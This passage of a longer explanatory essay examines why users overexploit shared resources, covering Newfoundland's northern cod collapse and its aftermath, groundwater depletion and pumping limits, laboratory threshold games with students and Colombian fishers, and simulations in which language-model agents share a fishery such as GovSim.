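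If the owner could rent the boat out for other work and clear $60,000 a year, he would stop fishing at 105 tonnes. A yearly subsidy of $30,000 for boats that fish would keep him fishing down to 60 tonnes.

Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, showed that even a sole owner, who bears the full loss from depleting the stock, may do best to fish it below its long-run target for a while if he has too many boats, then let it recover as the boats wear out. Money sunk in boats can therefore explain why owners cut back late, but the pressure lasts only if somebody keeps replacing the boats.

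*Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes how fishing fleets, like a ratchet, grow in good years but don't shrink in bad ones. Good years encourage people to buy boats and build processing plants. When catches return to normal, owners and workers ask the government for help, and it pays because many jobs are at stake.

Newfoundland had 15,000 fishers and 110 fish plants in 1975, and 35,000 fishers and 175 plants in 1980, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. People expected large catches after Canada extended its fishing limits in 1977. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, explain that managers could not resist the political pressure to let more people into the fishery. After the industry ran into a financial crisis in 1982, the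 federal and provincial governments merged the struggling offshore companies into Fishery Products International, which they sold to investors in 1987. By 1990 the province had 221 active plants.

These numbers show that capacity grew and that governments rescued it, but not that the rescue kept quotas high. Until the late 1980s, scientists' overestimates of the stock are enough to explain the quotas. The period after the 1989 internal review is a better test of whether economic pressure mattered, because the government then knew about the error. According to the encyclopedia, scientists recommended halving the quota and the government ignored them. Since the government also feared unemployment, economic pressure is a good explanation for the quotas in the last three years before the moratorium.

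Owners sometimes retire boats without a government buyout. In the offshore fleet, each company held a fixed share of the quota, which it could sell. According to the Auditor General of Canada's 1997 audit, *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, the number of offshore vessels fell greatly after this system became permanent in 1988. A company with a guaranteed share doesn't need extra boats to catch fish before its rivals do. The stock was also declining at the time, so the system may not explain the whole reduction.

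### Full nets from a shrinking stock

Cod remained easy to catch in some places until the end, which may have kept boats fishing when falling catches should have driven them out. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares research trawls from 1981 to 1992. The share of trawls that caught less than 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76% to 97%, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of trawls still caught more than 500 kilograms, and this share did not fall until after 1992.

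Suppose the three kinds of trawl caught an average of 20, 250 and 1,000 kilograms. The average over all trawls would have fallen by more than half, from about 85 to 39 kilograms. A skipper who could find the dense patches would still have averaged 1,000 kilograms per trawl. He would have had no financial reason to stop and little reason to believe the stock was in trouble.

Researchers disagree about why the patches lasted. The trawl comparison found no shift in where cod lived, but Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argued that cod moved south in the early 1990s. They reported about 450,000 tonnes there, at four times the density of the 1980s, while numbers fell in the north.

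### Aid for workers and the fleet that remained

In July 1992 the federal government offered displaced workers $225 a week. It expected to support 9,000 fishers and 10,000 plant workers, which Schrank and Roy call an underestimate. According to the encyclopedia, Newfoundland and Labrador lost nearly 30,000 jobs. In May 1994, as other groundfish stocks collapsed, the government introduced a larger programme, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS). It had $1.9 billion for five provinces. The programme was supposed to support people while they moved into other work and to help cut fishing capacity by at least half.

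The Auditor General of Canada's other 1997 audit, *Human Resources Development Canada*, reported that the government had planned for 26,500 participants but had about 40,000. Income support took 76% of the budget instead of the planned 36%. To pay for it, the government took money from capacity reduction, and in August 1996 it ended all help with finding other work.

Planners had expected 10% of participants to leave the programme each year, but by March 1997 only 0.5% had left in total. Participants' median income in 1995 was $14,721, almost the same as the $14,668 they had earned in a typical year before the closures. Many lived in small, isolated communities with high unemployment, so they might have stayed even with less support. The department running the programme replied that people who had lost their livelihoods needed money urgently.

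The government did buy back some fishing licences, but the price rose steeply:

| Programme | Licences bought back | Cost | Cost per licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod programme, from 1992 | 876 | $24.8 million | about $28,000 |
| TAGS, 1995–96 | 478 | $59.7 million | about $125,000 |

About 38% of the TAGS price compensated fishers for giving up future income support. That support gave fishers a reason to keep their licences, so the government had to pay more to buy them back. Aid payments do not explain the whole price increase, because the two programmes also bought from different groups, with TAGS accepting only full-time fishers. Only 333 people took early retirement, because fishers could get about as much from income support and keep their licences.

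The number of groundfish licences in Atlantic Canada fell 24%, from 17,193 in 1993 to 13,061 in 1997, a drop that includes licences the government cancelled. The auditors concluded that the fleet was still far too large, partly because the remaining licence holders included people who had historically caught most of the fish.

The auditors documented how aid made leaving the fishery less attractive, but they did not show that the remaining fishers pushed the government into reopening the cod fishery too early. They warned that TAGS might run out of money by May 1998, and the department allowed a limited inshore fishery for northern cod that same year. The timing suggests that fishing replaced some of the lost aid, but does not prove it.

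Capacity did fall substantially in the longer run. In 1996 the government issued 5,450 "core" licences for the inshore fishery and promised never to issue more, so newcomers had to buy out an existing licence holder. By 2010 there were 3,806, partly because a 2008 rule let one owner buy out another and combine their quotas. Schrank and Roy report that the inshore fleet shrank from 15,360 vessels in 1990 to 6,780 in 2010. These reductions came too late to prevent the collapse, but they mean a recovering cod stock now faces far fewer boats.

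### Crab and shrimp replace cod

Within a few years of the moratorium, snow crab and northern shrimp became abundant and fishers turned to them. By 1997, shellfish brought in $920 million, or 81% of the value of all fish landed in Atlantic Canada, according to Desautels (1999), then the country's Auditor General. The Auditor General of Canada's *Managing Atlantic Shellfish in a Sustainable Manner* (1999) found that fishing capacity was growing in these fisheries too, and that the department was encouraging more people to take part.

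Shellfish still dominate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Landings and Landed Value by Species* (2026) gives these preliminary figures for Newfoundland and Labrador in 2025:

| Species | Landings (tonnes) | Value to fishers | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow crab | 61,171 | $708 million | $11.57 |
| Northern shrimp | 27,870 | $143 million | $5.12 |
| Lobster | 8,842 | $136 million | $15.33 |
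| Cod, all stocks | 28,489 | $62 million | $2.19 |
| All species | 230,421 | $1,274 million | $5.53 |

The department has also published a higher figure in the Government of Canada's *Northern Cod* (2026), which puts northern cod alone at $75 million, or 6% of the province's total. That figure is based on 32,700 tonnes of landings, which accounts for most of the difference. The department warns that its figures may not match because quota seasons and calendar years differ.

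Whether shellfish made up for the lost cod depends on the measure used. Schrank and Roy judged in 2013 that the fishery was worth much more than before the moratorium. According to the encyclopedia, it never returned to its mid-1980s height, when cod alone was worth about $700 million to the economy. That figure may include processing and exports, so it isn't comparable with what fishers receive for their catch. Neither comparison is clearly adjusted for inflation.

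The loss of jobs is clearer. The number of fish-plant workers fell from 25,160 in 1990 to 14,770 in 2002 and 9,214 in 2012. Crab and shrimp need less labour, so the new fishery could replace the value of the catch without replacing the jobs.

Cod eat shrimp and young snow crab, so a larger cod stock could reduce the shellfish catches that most fishers now depend on for income. At 2025 prices, a 10% fall in the crab catch would cost about $71 million, more than the province's whole cod catch was worth. A cod recovery might not cause a loss that large, since water temperature also affects crab and shrimp. Schrank and Roy asked whether the effort to restore cod had any motive besides sentimentality. They also pointed out that if warming ruined the shellfish fisheries, a recovered cod stock might save the industry.

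### Is Newfoundland in a gilded trap?

In a gilded trap, people earn so much from a resource that they disregard the risks of depending on it. Steneck and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Creation of a Gilded Trap by the High Economic Value of the Maine Lobster Fishery*. After fishing removed cod and other large predators from the Gulf of Maine, lobsters became so abundant that they provided over 80% of the value of Maine's catch. Fishers and managers saw this as a success, but the income discouraged them from restoring a more varied fishery, and disease or warmer water could eliminate most of that income.

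Newfoundland has the same kind of dependence. Shellfish provided 86% of the value of its catch in 2025, and snow crab alone provided 56%, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Economy 2026* (2026). The value of the crab catch rose 62% that year, mostly because the price rose 49%. A fall in price could reverse that gain just as quickly. Crab numbers can also drop sharply. The encyclopedia reports that Fisheries and Oceans Canada announced a decline of more than 80% in 2017.

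The evidence that shellfish income kept cod from recovering is weaker. Managers or fishers would have had to keep cod numbers low, or neglect the stock's recovery, to protect crab and shrimp. Instead, the records show that the harvesters' union asked for larger cod quotas and the government tried to rebuild the stock. Shellfish may even have helped cod by giving boats something else to catch. Newfoundland is therefore an example of risky dependence, but not clearly one of resistance to recovery.

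It is also uncertain whether the loss of cod caused the shellfish boom. Fewer cod would have eaten fewer crab and shrimp, but both also benefited from the cold water of the early 1990s. The boom closely followed the collapse, which fits either explanation.

### Whether waiting pays, and who gains from a larger quota

The more depleted a stock is, the less financially attractive it is to rebuild, because the returns take longer to arrive. In the earlier worked example, a stock of 50 thousand tonnes needed about 33 years without fishing to reach half its unfished size. At 5% interest, a dollar earned in 33 years is worth about 20 cents today. A fisher with a loan to repay would do better to catch the fish now, even if society would gain from waiting.

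Once the northern cod stock began to grow by about 19% a year, fish left in the water gained value faster than money in a bank. Fishing also stayed light in those years. The records therefore do not support the claim that economic pressure prevented northern cod from rebuilding after 2004. The claim is more plausible for the inshore fishery of 1998 to 2002, when the stock was hardly growing and leaving fish in the water brought no visible gain.

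The pressure for larger catches has since returned. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) explains that industry leaders wanted higher quotas to rebuild markets and expand processing capacity. This resembles the first step of the ratchet, in which good years bring new investment. It will be clearer whether the ratchet is repeating if the stock declines and the owners of the new capacity ask for help.

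The 2026 quota increase of 21,000 tonnes would be worth about $48 million at 2025 prices. Using the shares in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*, it was divided as follows:

| Group | 2025 quota (tonnes) | 2026 quota (tonnes) | Share of the increase | Value of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inshore boats | 30,400 | 41,300 | 52% | $25 million |
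| Larger boats | 3,800 | 11,806 | 38% | $18 million |
| Indigenous and special allocations | 3,801 | 5,895 | 10% | $5 million |

Inshore boats gained the most fish, but the quota for larger boats more than tripled. About 1,175 enterprises took part in the fishery in 2025. If all were inshore, each would gain about 9 tonnes, worth roughly $21,000 before costs. The offshore gain goes to far fewer owners, since Newfoundland had only 23 offshore vessels in 2010. Foreign fleets receive a further 5% under an international agreement, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance*.

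The groups disagree about how to divide the fish. FFAW-Unifor (2026), the harvesters' union, welcomed the decision but objected to the smaller inshore share and the growth in offshore access. The Nunatsiavut Government, which represents Labrador Inuit, argued that its people still lacked fair access to fish that live largely next to their territory. A higher quota makes such disputes easier to settle because every group can receive more fish even if its share falls, while a later cut would take fish from all of them.

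The federal government estimates that the 2026 catch could be worth about $200 million in a favourable market. At the 2025 price, the full quota of 59,000 tonnes would bring in about $135 million. To reach $200 million, fishers would need to land the whole quota at a price almost 50% above that of 2025.

### Losses that lasted longer than the collapse

Newfoundland and Labrador's population fell from 568,474 in 1991 to 512,930 in 2001, a drop of almost 10%. Many residents moved away because the fishery no longer offered work, but census totals do not record why people left, so nobody can attribute the whole decline to cod. The population started to grow again after 2006 and reached 549,911 in 2025.

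Oil was the main reason for the economic recovery. Offshore production began in 1997, and by 2011 oil and related services made up about a third of the province's economy, while fishing and fish processing made up 1.7%. The new jobs were mostly in and around the capital, St. John's. Unemployment in 2012 was 7.2% there and 18.8% on the Burin Peninsula, which had been one of the most developed rural areas before the moratorium. The loss persisted in places that had depended on fish, but provincial averages don't show it.

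Some of this damage occurred long after 1992. Two companies bought the main parts of Fishery Products International in 2007 and promised to maintain jobs for five years. When those promises expired, they permanently closed plants at Burin, Marystown and Port Union. Schrank and Roy note that such plants were often a small town's only large employer, but that the industry had always had too many of them. Some plants might have closed anyway, so the closures cannot all be attributed to the cod collapse.

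Most of the cod income is still missing because boats are allowed to catch so few fish. At the 2025 price, the 240,000 tonnes of northern cod that boats caught each year in the 1980s would be worth about $550 million, though such a large catch would probably lower the price. The loss of plants, workers and buyers may also limit the recovery. Boats landed only 86% of the 2025 quota, but bad weather or low prices could also explain the shortfall.

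### Why farmers keep pumping

Farmers who depend on wells also invest in equipment that they cannot easily use elsewhere. Falling water levels should discourage pumping, because lifting water farther takes more energy. A pump that is 40% efficient uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours to raise a cubic metre of water by 30 metres, and about 0.7 to raise it by 100 metres. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a farmer who uses 5,000 cubic metres on a hectare would pay about $100 to pump it from 30 metres and $340 from 100 metres.

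Cheap power removes much of this incentive. In parts of India, farmers pay nothing for electricity or a fixed fee based on the size of the pump, so another hour of pumping adds nothing to the bill. Depletion then costs the farmer little until the well runs dry or the pump can no longer lift the water.

At that point farmers who can afford it may drill deeper. Perrone and Jasechko (2019), in *Deeper well drilling an unsustainable stopgap to groundwater depletion*, compiled records of nearly 12 million wells in the United States and found that new wells were getting deeper in more places than they were getting shallower. Drilling records don't show why people drilled deeper, and one other reason is to avoid polluted water. A deeper well is another sunk cost, and its owner has good reason to keep using it.

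Water law can also penalise saving water. Kansas can cancel a water right if its holder leaves it unused for five years in a row without an accepted reason. A farmer who expects to need the water later may therefore pump some of it now. In 2012 Kansas removed this risk for groundwater in areas where it no longer issues new rights.

### A limit that farmers chose

Farmers in part of Sheridan County, in northwest Kansas, agreed to limit their pumping from 2013. Each could use up to 55 inches (1.4 metres) of water on their irrigated land over five years, and save water in wet years for dry ones. The state made the limit binding, so nobody could gain by ignoring it while neighbours cut back.

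Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, compared these farms with others nearby and estimated that the limit reduced water use by about 26%. Farmers made most of this cut by putting less water on the same crops. In a separate comparison, Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, found that corn growers under the limit had slightly lower yields but about 4% more cash left after expenses, because they spent less on pumping and other inputs.

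The effect on water use is well measured, because Kansas requires meters on these wells and the researchers had neighbouring farms for comparison. The effect on income is less certain, because the estimate relies on a small number of farmers who volunteered their accounts. Farmers who expected large losses would also have been less likely to agree to a limit, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

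A cut of this size may only slow depletion. In the earlier hypothetical aquifer, it would reduce the yearly fall in the water level from 20 to 13 centimetres. The Kansas agreement shows that farmers can pump a quarter less without losing much income. Ending a decline could require a much larger and more expensive cut.

### Saudi wheat and displaced demand

From the late 1970s, the Saudi government paid farmers far more than the world price for wheat, which they irrigated with groundwater that rain barely replaces. By the early 1990s the country was growing about 4 million tonnes a year and had become a major exporter. In 2008 the government decided to phase out its purchases, and it ended them in 2016.

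Many farmers switched to alfalfa, which they sold as feed for dairy cows. Wheat grows in the cooler months, but farmers irrigate alfalfa all year, so a hectare of it can use several times as much water. The government had removed the incentive to grow wheat without limiting the water that farmers could pump for alfalfa. It later restricted alfalfa and other green fodder, and has since resumed buying some local wheat.

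Some of the demand then moved abroad. In 2014 Almarai, a large Saudi dairy company, bought farmland in Arizona to grow alfalfa and ship it home. The land was in an area where the state did not limit groundwater pumping. Almarai said the purchase was in line with the Saudi government's policy of conserving water at home, so timing is not the only evidence linking the purchase to that policy. The policy's net water savings are harder to establish, because wheat purchases are a poor measure of pumping and the water used to grow Saudi cattle feed elsewhere has to be subtracted from any savings at home.

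## Experiments with people who harvest near a threshold

Historical records rarely show what users would have done if they had known that their resource could collapse for good. Experimenters can test this by giving some groups a resource with a threshold and other groups the same resource without one. In theory, a threshold can make even selfish users hold back, but this effect depends largely on whether they know where the threshold is.

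### Why selfish users may stop at a known threshold

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models a resource that refills completely each year unless total use exceeds a threshold, after which it never refills. Diekert's example is a freshwater reservoir that salt water would spoil if people drew it down too far.

Suppose two users share a reservoir of 100 units and can safely take 60 a year between them. Each values a unit of water next year as much as 0.9 units today. If both take 30 a year, each gets water worth 30/(1 − 0.9), or 300 units today. If one instead takes all 70 units the other leaves this year, he gets nothing afterwards. As long as each expects the other to stop at 30, neither gains by taking more.

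In general, stopping at the threshold is in each user's interest if

$$\frac{u(T/N)}{1-\beta} \geq u\left(R-\frac{N-1}{N}T\right)$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $N$ is the number of users, $R$ is the amount available, $\beta$ is the value today of a unit next year, and $u$ is the benefit a user gets from an amount of water. In the example, $u$ is simply the number of units.

Impatience and distrust can each undermine this restraint. If a unit next year is worth only half a unit today, 30 units a year are worth 60, and each user would rather take 70 now. Together they would still do better by holding back, since their combined yearly harvests are worth 120 and the full reservoir only 100. A user who expects his neighbour to empty the reservoir has no reason to leave any water, so distrust always makes a race to empty it a possible outcome.

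### When nobody knows where the threshold is

If the threshold is unknown, the users know only that their present use has not crossed it. Suppose they take 40 units a year in total and believe the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. Taking 15 more would then carry a 25% risk of collapse. A user who increases his own share keeps all the extra water this year, while his neighbour bears half the loss if the reservoir collapses.

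Solving Diekert's model for this example gives the following increases, assuming that the users avoid an outright race:

| Number of users | Increase in total use | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 units | 22% |
| 2 | 16.7 units | 28% |
| 10 | 43.3 units | 72% |

If the reservoir survives, the users stay at the new level for good. They would learn nothing about where the threshold is by waiting, so they have no reason to delay an increase worth trying. They also become more careful as they have more to lose. Two users who already knew they could safely take 55 units would not risk any increase.

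Earlier models, in which users choose only once, predicted that people would avoid a known threshold and cross an unknown one. Diekert argues that this sharp contrast disappears when users can keep drawing on the resource for years. Uncertainty still leads them to use more, but the resource can be valuable enough to persuade them not to risk crossing the threshold.

### Paying to stay on the safe side

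The sharp contrast did appear in the laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. They contributed money to avoid a shared loss, much as countries pay to cut emissions, rather than harvesting a resource.

Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every group member €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group contributed too few. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once.

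When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. All ten succeeded when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups failed, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. These groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average.

The difference comes from what a student gets back for a chip, which costs €1. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students give 135 chips, a student who gives 14 instead of 15 saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip lowers the risk of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student. Every chip also earns him 5 cents, so he gets back 20 cents for his euro. The group as a whole gets back €2, so all would be better off if everyone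 paid.

By the same reasoning, a €1 chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges and ten groups for each:

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
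|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 condition, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. But narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid it. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it locates the threshold quite precisely. The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share some groups and are not fully independent.

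### Harvesting a stock that people can watch

Unlike these students, harvesters can see the stock change and adjust. In a laboratory experiment with 150 people from the Stockholm University campus, 41 groups, mostly of four, each shared a stock of 50 units. The players chose their catches privately, learned the new stock size after each round, and could talk whenever they liked. They did not know when the game would end. In 20 groups, regrowth dropped from seven units a round to one if the stock fell below 20. The other 21 had no threshold.

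The groups with a threshold overharvested less and earned more, partly because more of them reached agreements and kept them. Even among groups that kept an agreement, those with a threshold earned about 86% of the possible maximum, compared with 66–69% for the others. A fully cooperative group should avoid a low stock with or without a threshold, so the danger seems to have improved how the players talked and planned. The threshold groups fell short of the maximum mostly because they caught too little.

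Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, set the probability that such a drop in regrowth existed at 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. The probability did not change how likely people were to fish past the possible threshold. When the drop was likely or certain to exist, groups seemed more ready to agree on a plan at the start, and groups with an early agreement were more likely to avoid the drop.

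People who fish for a living might behave differently from students. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar game with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish, and players earned about 14 US cents for each fish they caught. After six rounds without a threshold, the researchers restored the stock to 50 and randomly assigned 16 groups to each of four conditions for ten more rounds.

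In the control condition, nothing changed. In the other three conditions, a climate event had already happened, had a 50% chance of happening each round, or had an unknown chance between 10% and 90%. After the event, a stock below 28 grew by only one fish a round, instead of the usual five or ten. The researchers drew coloured stones to decide whether the event occurred, but did not show the fishers the result.

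The fishers took less when a threshold was certain or possible. *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change* (Schill and Rocha, 2019) reports median stocks of 27 fish in the control groups, about 29 with a certain threshold, and 31 in both conditions where the threshold was only possible. Five of the 16 control groups used up their stock, but none of the groups facing an unknown chance of a threshold did. With so few groups, the differences in stock size are only weak evidence. Even the clearest difference, between the control groups and those facing an unknown chance, had about an 8% probability of arising by luck.

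Rocha and colleagues analysed individual fishers' catches and found the largest reduction with the 50% risk. Both analyses use the same games, so neither independently confirms the other, and they leave it unclear which kind of uncertainty made fishers most careful.

Where the fishers lived mattered at least as much as the threshold. In one community, about 90% of the groups facing a certain or possible threshold crossed it, compared with 25% in another. After accounting for how groups had played earlier, Schill and Rocha estimated that an unknown chance of a threshold raised the median stock by 7.6 fish, while belonging to the worst-performing community rather than the best lowered it by 10.2. They concluded in the published version, *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (2023), that unequal catches and community differences could cancel the benefit of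 a threshold.

*Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023) reports another experiment in which fishers facing a possible drop in regrowth were more likely to agree on limits. Most groups with agreements caught less than the stock could support. This reduced their income but kept them from crossing the threshold, much as in Stockholm.

### Why uncertainty hurt in one game and not in another

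The German students did not know where the threshold was. The Colombian fishers did not always know whether a threshold existed, but they knew that leaving 28 fish was safe in every condition, which gave them a number to agree on.

Caution also cost little in Colombia. Without a threshold, the stock grew by ten fish a round whether the group left 20 or 28, so leaving 28 meant giving up eight fish only once, or about 28 cents per person. In the German experiment, a student's fair share of the cost was €6 when the threshold was known to be 150 chips, but €11 if the group wanted to be safe against any threshold up to 200.

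Uncertainty may also have helped the fishers trust one another. Schill and Rocha suggest that fishers who saw an unexpectedly small stock could blame the climate event instead of each other. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The effect would also be weaker where people can see how much their neighbours catch.

Uncertainty sometimes leads people to harvest more. In a different game described by the IASC, an association for the study of commons, small-scale Colombian fishermen responded to uncertainty by fishing more. The researchers thought uncertainty made selfish choices less damaging to a fisherman's self-esteem. Schill and Rocha also cite several experiments in which people overused a resource because they were unsure how much of it there was or how fast it would regrow. Not knowing whether a threshold exists seems to be less harmful than not knowing where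 it is or how much is left.

### Talking and keeping promises

None of the experiments with full results compared groups that could communicate with groups that could not, so they don't measure the effect of communication. In the Colombian game, fishers who made agreements in more rounds took a smaller share of the stock. But cooperative people may be more likely to reach agreements, and groups that did well before the threshold appeared also tended to do well afterwards.

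The German experiments show that communication is not enough when the incentives are poor. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, students pledged an average of about 16 chips each but gave only about eight. Many used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. When students knew the threshold, nearly all of them gave at least what they had promised, because a single broken promise could cost every member of the group €15.

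### Could players restore a collapsed stock?

The Stockholm and Colombian games allowed the stock to recover, but the German experiments did not. In Stockholm, a stock that had fallen below 20 units had to reach 25 before normal regrowth returned, which is a small form of hysteresis. In Colombia, a stock reduced to 20 fish after the climate event needed eight rounds without any catch to get back to 28. The fishers did not know how many rounds remained, so waiting that long was risky.

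Both harvest games started with a full stock, so they mainly test whether people prevent a collapse. To study recovery, researchers could start some groups just below the threshold and others just above it, with the same number of rounds left. The difference in catches would show whether people give up on a depleted resource or harvest less to restore it.

### From the games to northern cod

Players always learned the exact size of the stock, whereas in the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated northern cod by as much as 100%. With an error that large, even a careful group in the Colombian game would collapse its stock. If the fishers had 25 fish but believed they had 50, they might take 22 to leave a safe 28. Only three would remain, too few to reproduce.

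The position of any threshold was even less certain. Even for St Pierre Bank cod, plausible values for the Allee-effect threshold differ by a factor of about two.

Past use is also a poorer guide to what is safe than in Diekert's basic model, where any amount that has not yet caused a collapse is safe forever. That assumption is reasonable for a reservoir that refills every year and spoils as soon as use crosses the threshold. But a catch can look safe for years while it removes the fish that would have spawned later. Catches of northern cod held steady for much of the 1980s before the stock collapsed.

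Players could respond to a smaller stock within minutes, and the whole Colombian workshop lasted three hours. Northern cod mature so slowly that fishers may wait most of a decade to learn whether restraint has worked. The players also risked only part of a day's pay, whereas a fisher with a loan to repay could lose his boat.

The groups in the games were small, admitted no newcomers and set their own catches, whereas the cod fishery had a growing number of fishers and a government that set quotas with jobs in mind. The games more closely resemble Sheridan County, where farmers chose their own pumping limit, but the state enforced that limit, so the farmers did not have to rely on one another's promises.

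## Simulations in which AI agents share a harvest

In the experiments with people, a threshold made players more careful as long as they knew which stock level was safe. Researchers have also built such games for AI agents. They write the rule for how the resource grows, so a simulated lake stays ruined only if that rule prevents recovery. When a study reports that agents collapsed a commons, the agents may only have harvested too much, or the rules may also have prevented the resource from recovering.

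### From an orchard to a lake

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Pérolat and colleagues (2017) let simulated agents gather apples on a shared map. The agents learned by reinforcement, repeating actions that had brought them apples. New apples appeared faster where others remained nearby, and a patch emptied of apples never regrew. This resembles an Allee effect, because the last apples in a patch produced few new ones. As the agents became better at gathering, they began to empty patches, which then stayed bare for the rest of the game.

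Many later studies of LLM agents build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything again. Each agent can take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake, because the 50 tons left double to 100. The instructions explain these rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. Two other scenarios replace the fish with grass on a pasture and clean water in a river, but keep the same arithmetic.

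Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each scenario five times for up to 12 simulated months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained it for the full 12 months. For four of those eight, each agent's total catch averaged exactly 20 tons. At that average, five agents would have emptied the lake in the first month, before they had talked.

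Discussion helped the four most successful models, which overused the resource about 22% more without it. In most conversations, agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. The harvest experiments with people did not compare harvesting with and without discussion, so GovSim gives more direct evidence on communication, although only for AI agents.

The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. The researchers describe the sentence as prompting a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. But it also told the agents the safe limit, which many of them could not work out. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Help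 with arithmetic may therefore explain much of the improvement.

The GovSim lake recovers quickly from any level above its cutoff of 5 tons. If the agents stopped fishing at 6 tons, the stock would grow to 12, 24, 48 and then 96 tons in four months. At 4 tons it would never recover. The stock still doubles each month when it is just above 5 tons, so a collapse is permanent only because of the cutoff the designers chose.

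### The same arithmetic with a different story

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery scenario, running each of the original models they tested three times. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run. GPT-4o's earlier figure of 53% was lower, but it also covered the pasture and river scenarios, in which models generally did worse.

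GPT-4o agents survived partly by catching little. They took about 59% of the lake's potential yield, while GPT-4-turbo agents took 100%. The Stockholm groups that faced a threshold also lost income mostly by catching too little.

In a new scenario mathematically equivalent to the fishery, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it became unlivable. Eight of eleven models lasted the full 12 months in every run, compared with three in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the agents take losses more seriously than gains. The agents also discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, which they had not done when fishing. A model's survival rate thus depends on how the scenario is described and does not measure a general ability to manage a commons.

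Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of different models fishing the same lake. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, emptied the lake in the first month when all five agents used it. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one run out of three, and with three or four it never survived. The GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches after talking to the others, but the first harvest came before the first conversation and sometimes left too few fish. A capable majority does not always save the lake, since a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

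### From five agents to hundreds

Asking a language model for every decision becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies meant to serve the group and 512 meant to serve the individual. The resulting programs played one another for 20 rounds. They could respond to the size of the stock and to how many players had held back, but could not communicate or identify one another.

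In the game with a shared stock, a restrained player takes a share of $1/(2n)$ and an intensive player takes $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of players. If a fraction $x$ of the full stock is left after the harvest, the next round starts with

$$x + 2x(1 - x)$$

or with a full stock if this is more than 1. If everyone holds back, half of a full stock remains and it refills completely. If everyone takes the larger share, nothing remains and the loss is permanent. However, a single restrained player among 64 leaves 1/128 of a full stock, which nearly triples by the next round. A very small stock keeps growing as long as more than two-thirds of the players hold back. The rule therefore has no threshold above zero, and the smallest stocks grow fastest per head.

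Each group's score is its total earnings on a scale from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. In groups of 64, Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about 50%, even with no selfish players. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well in groups of every size.

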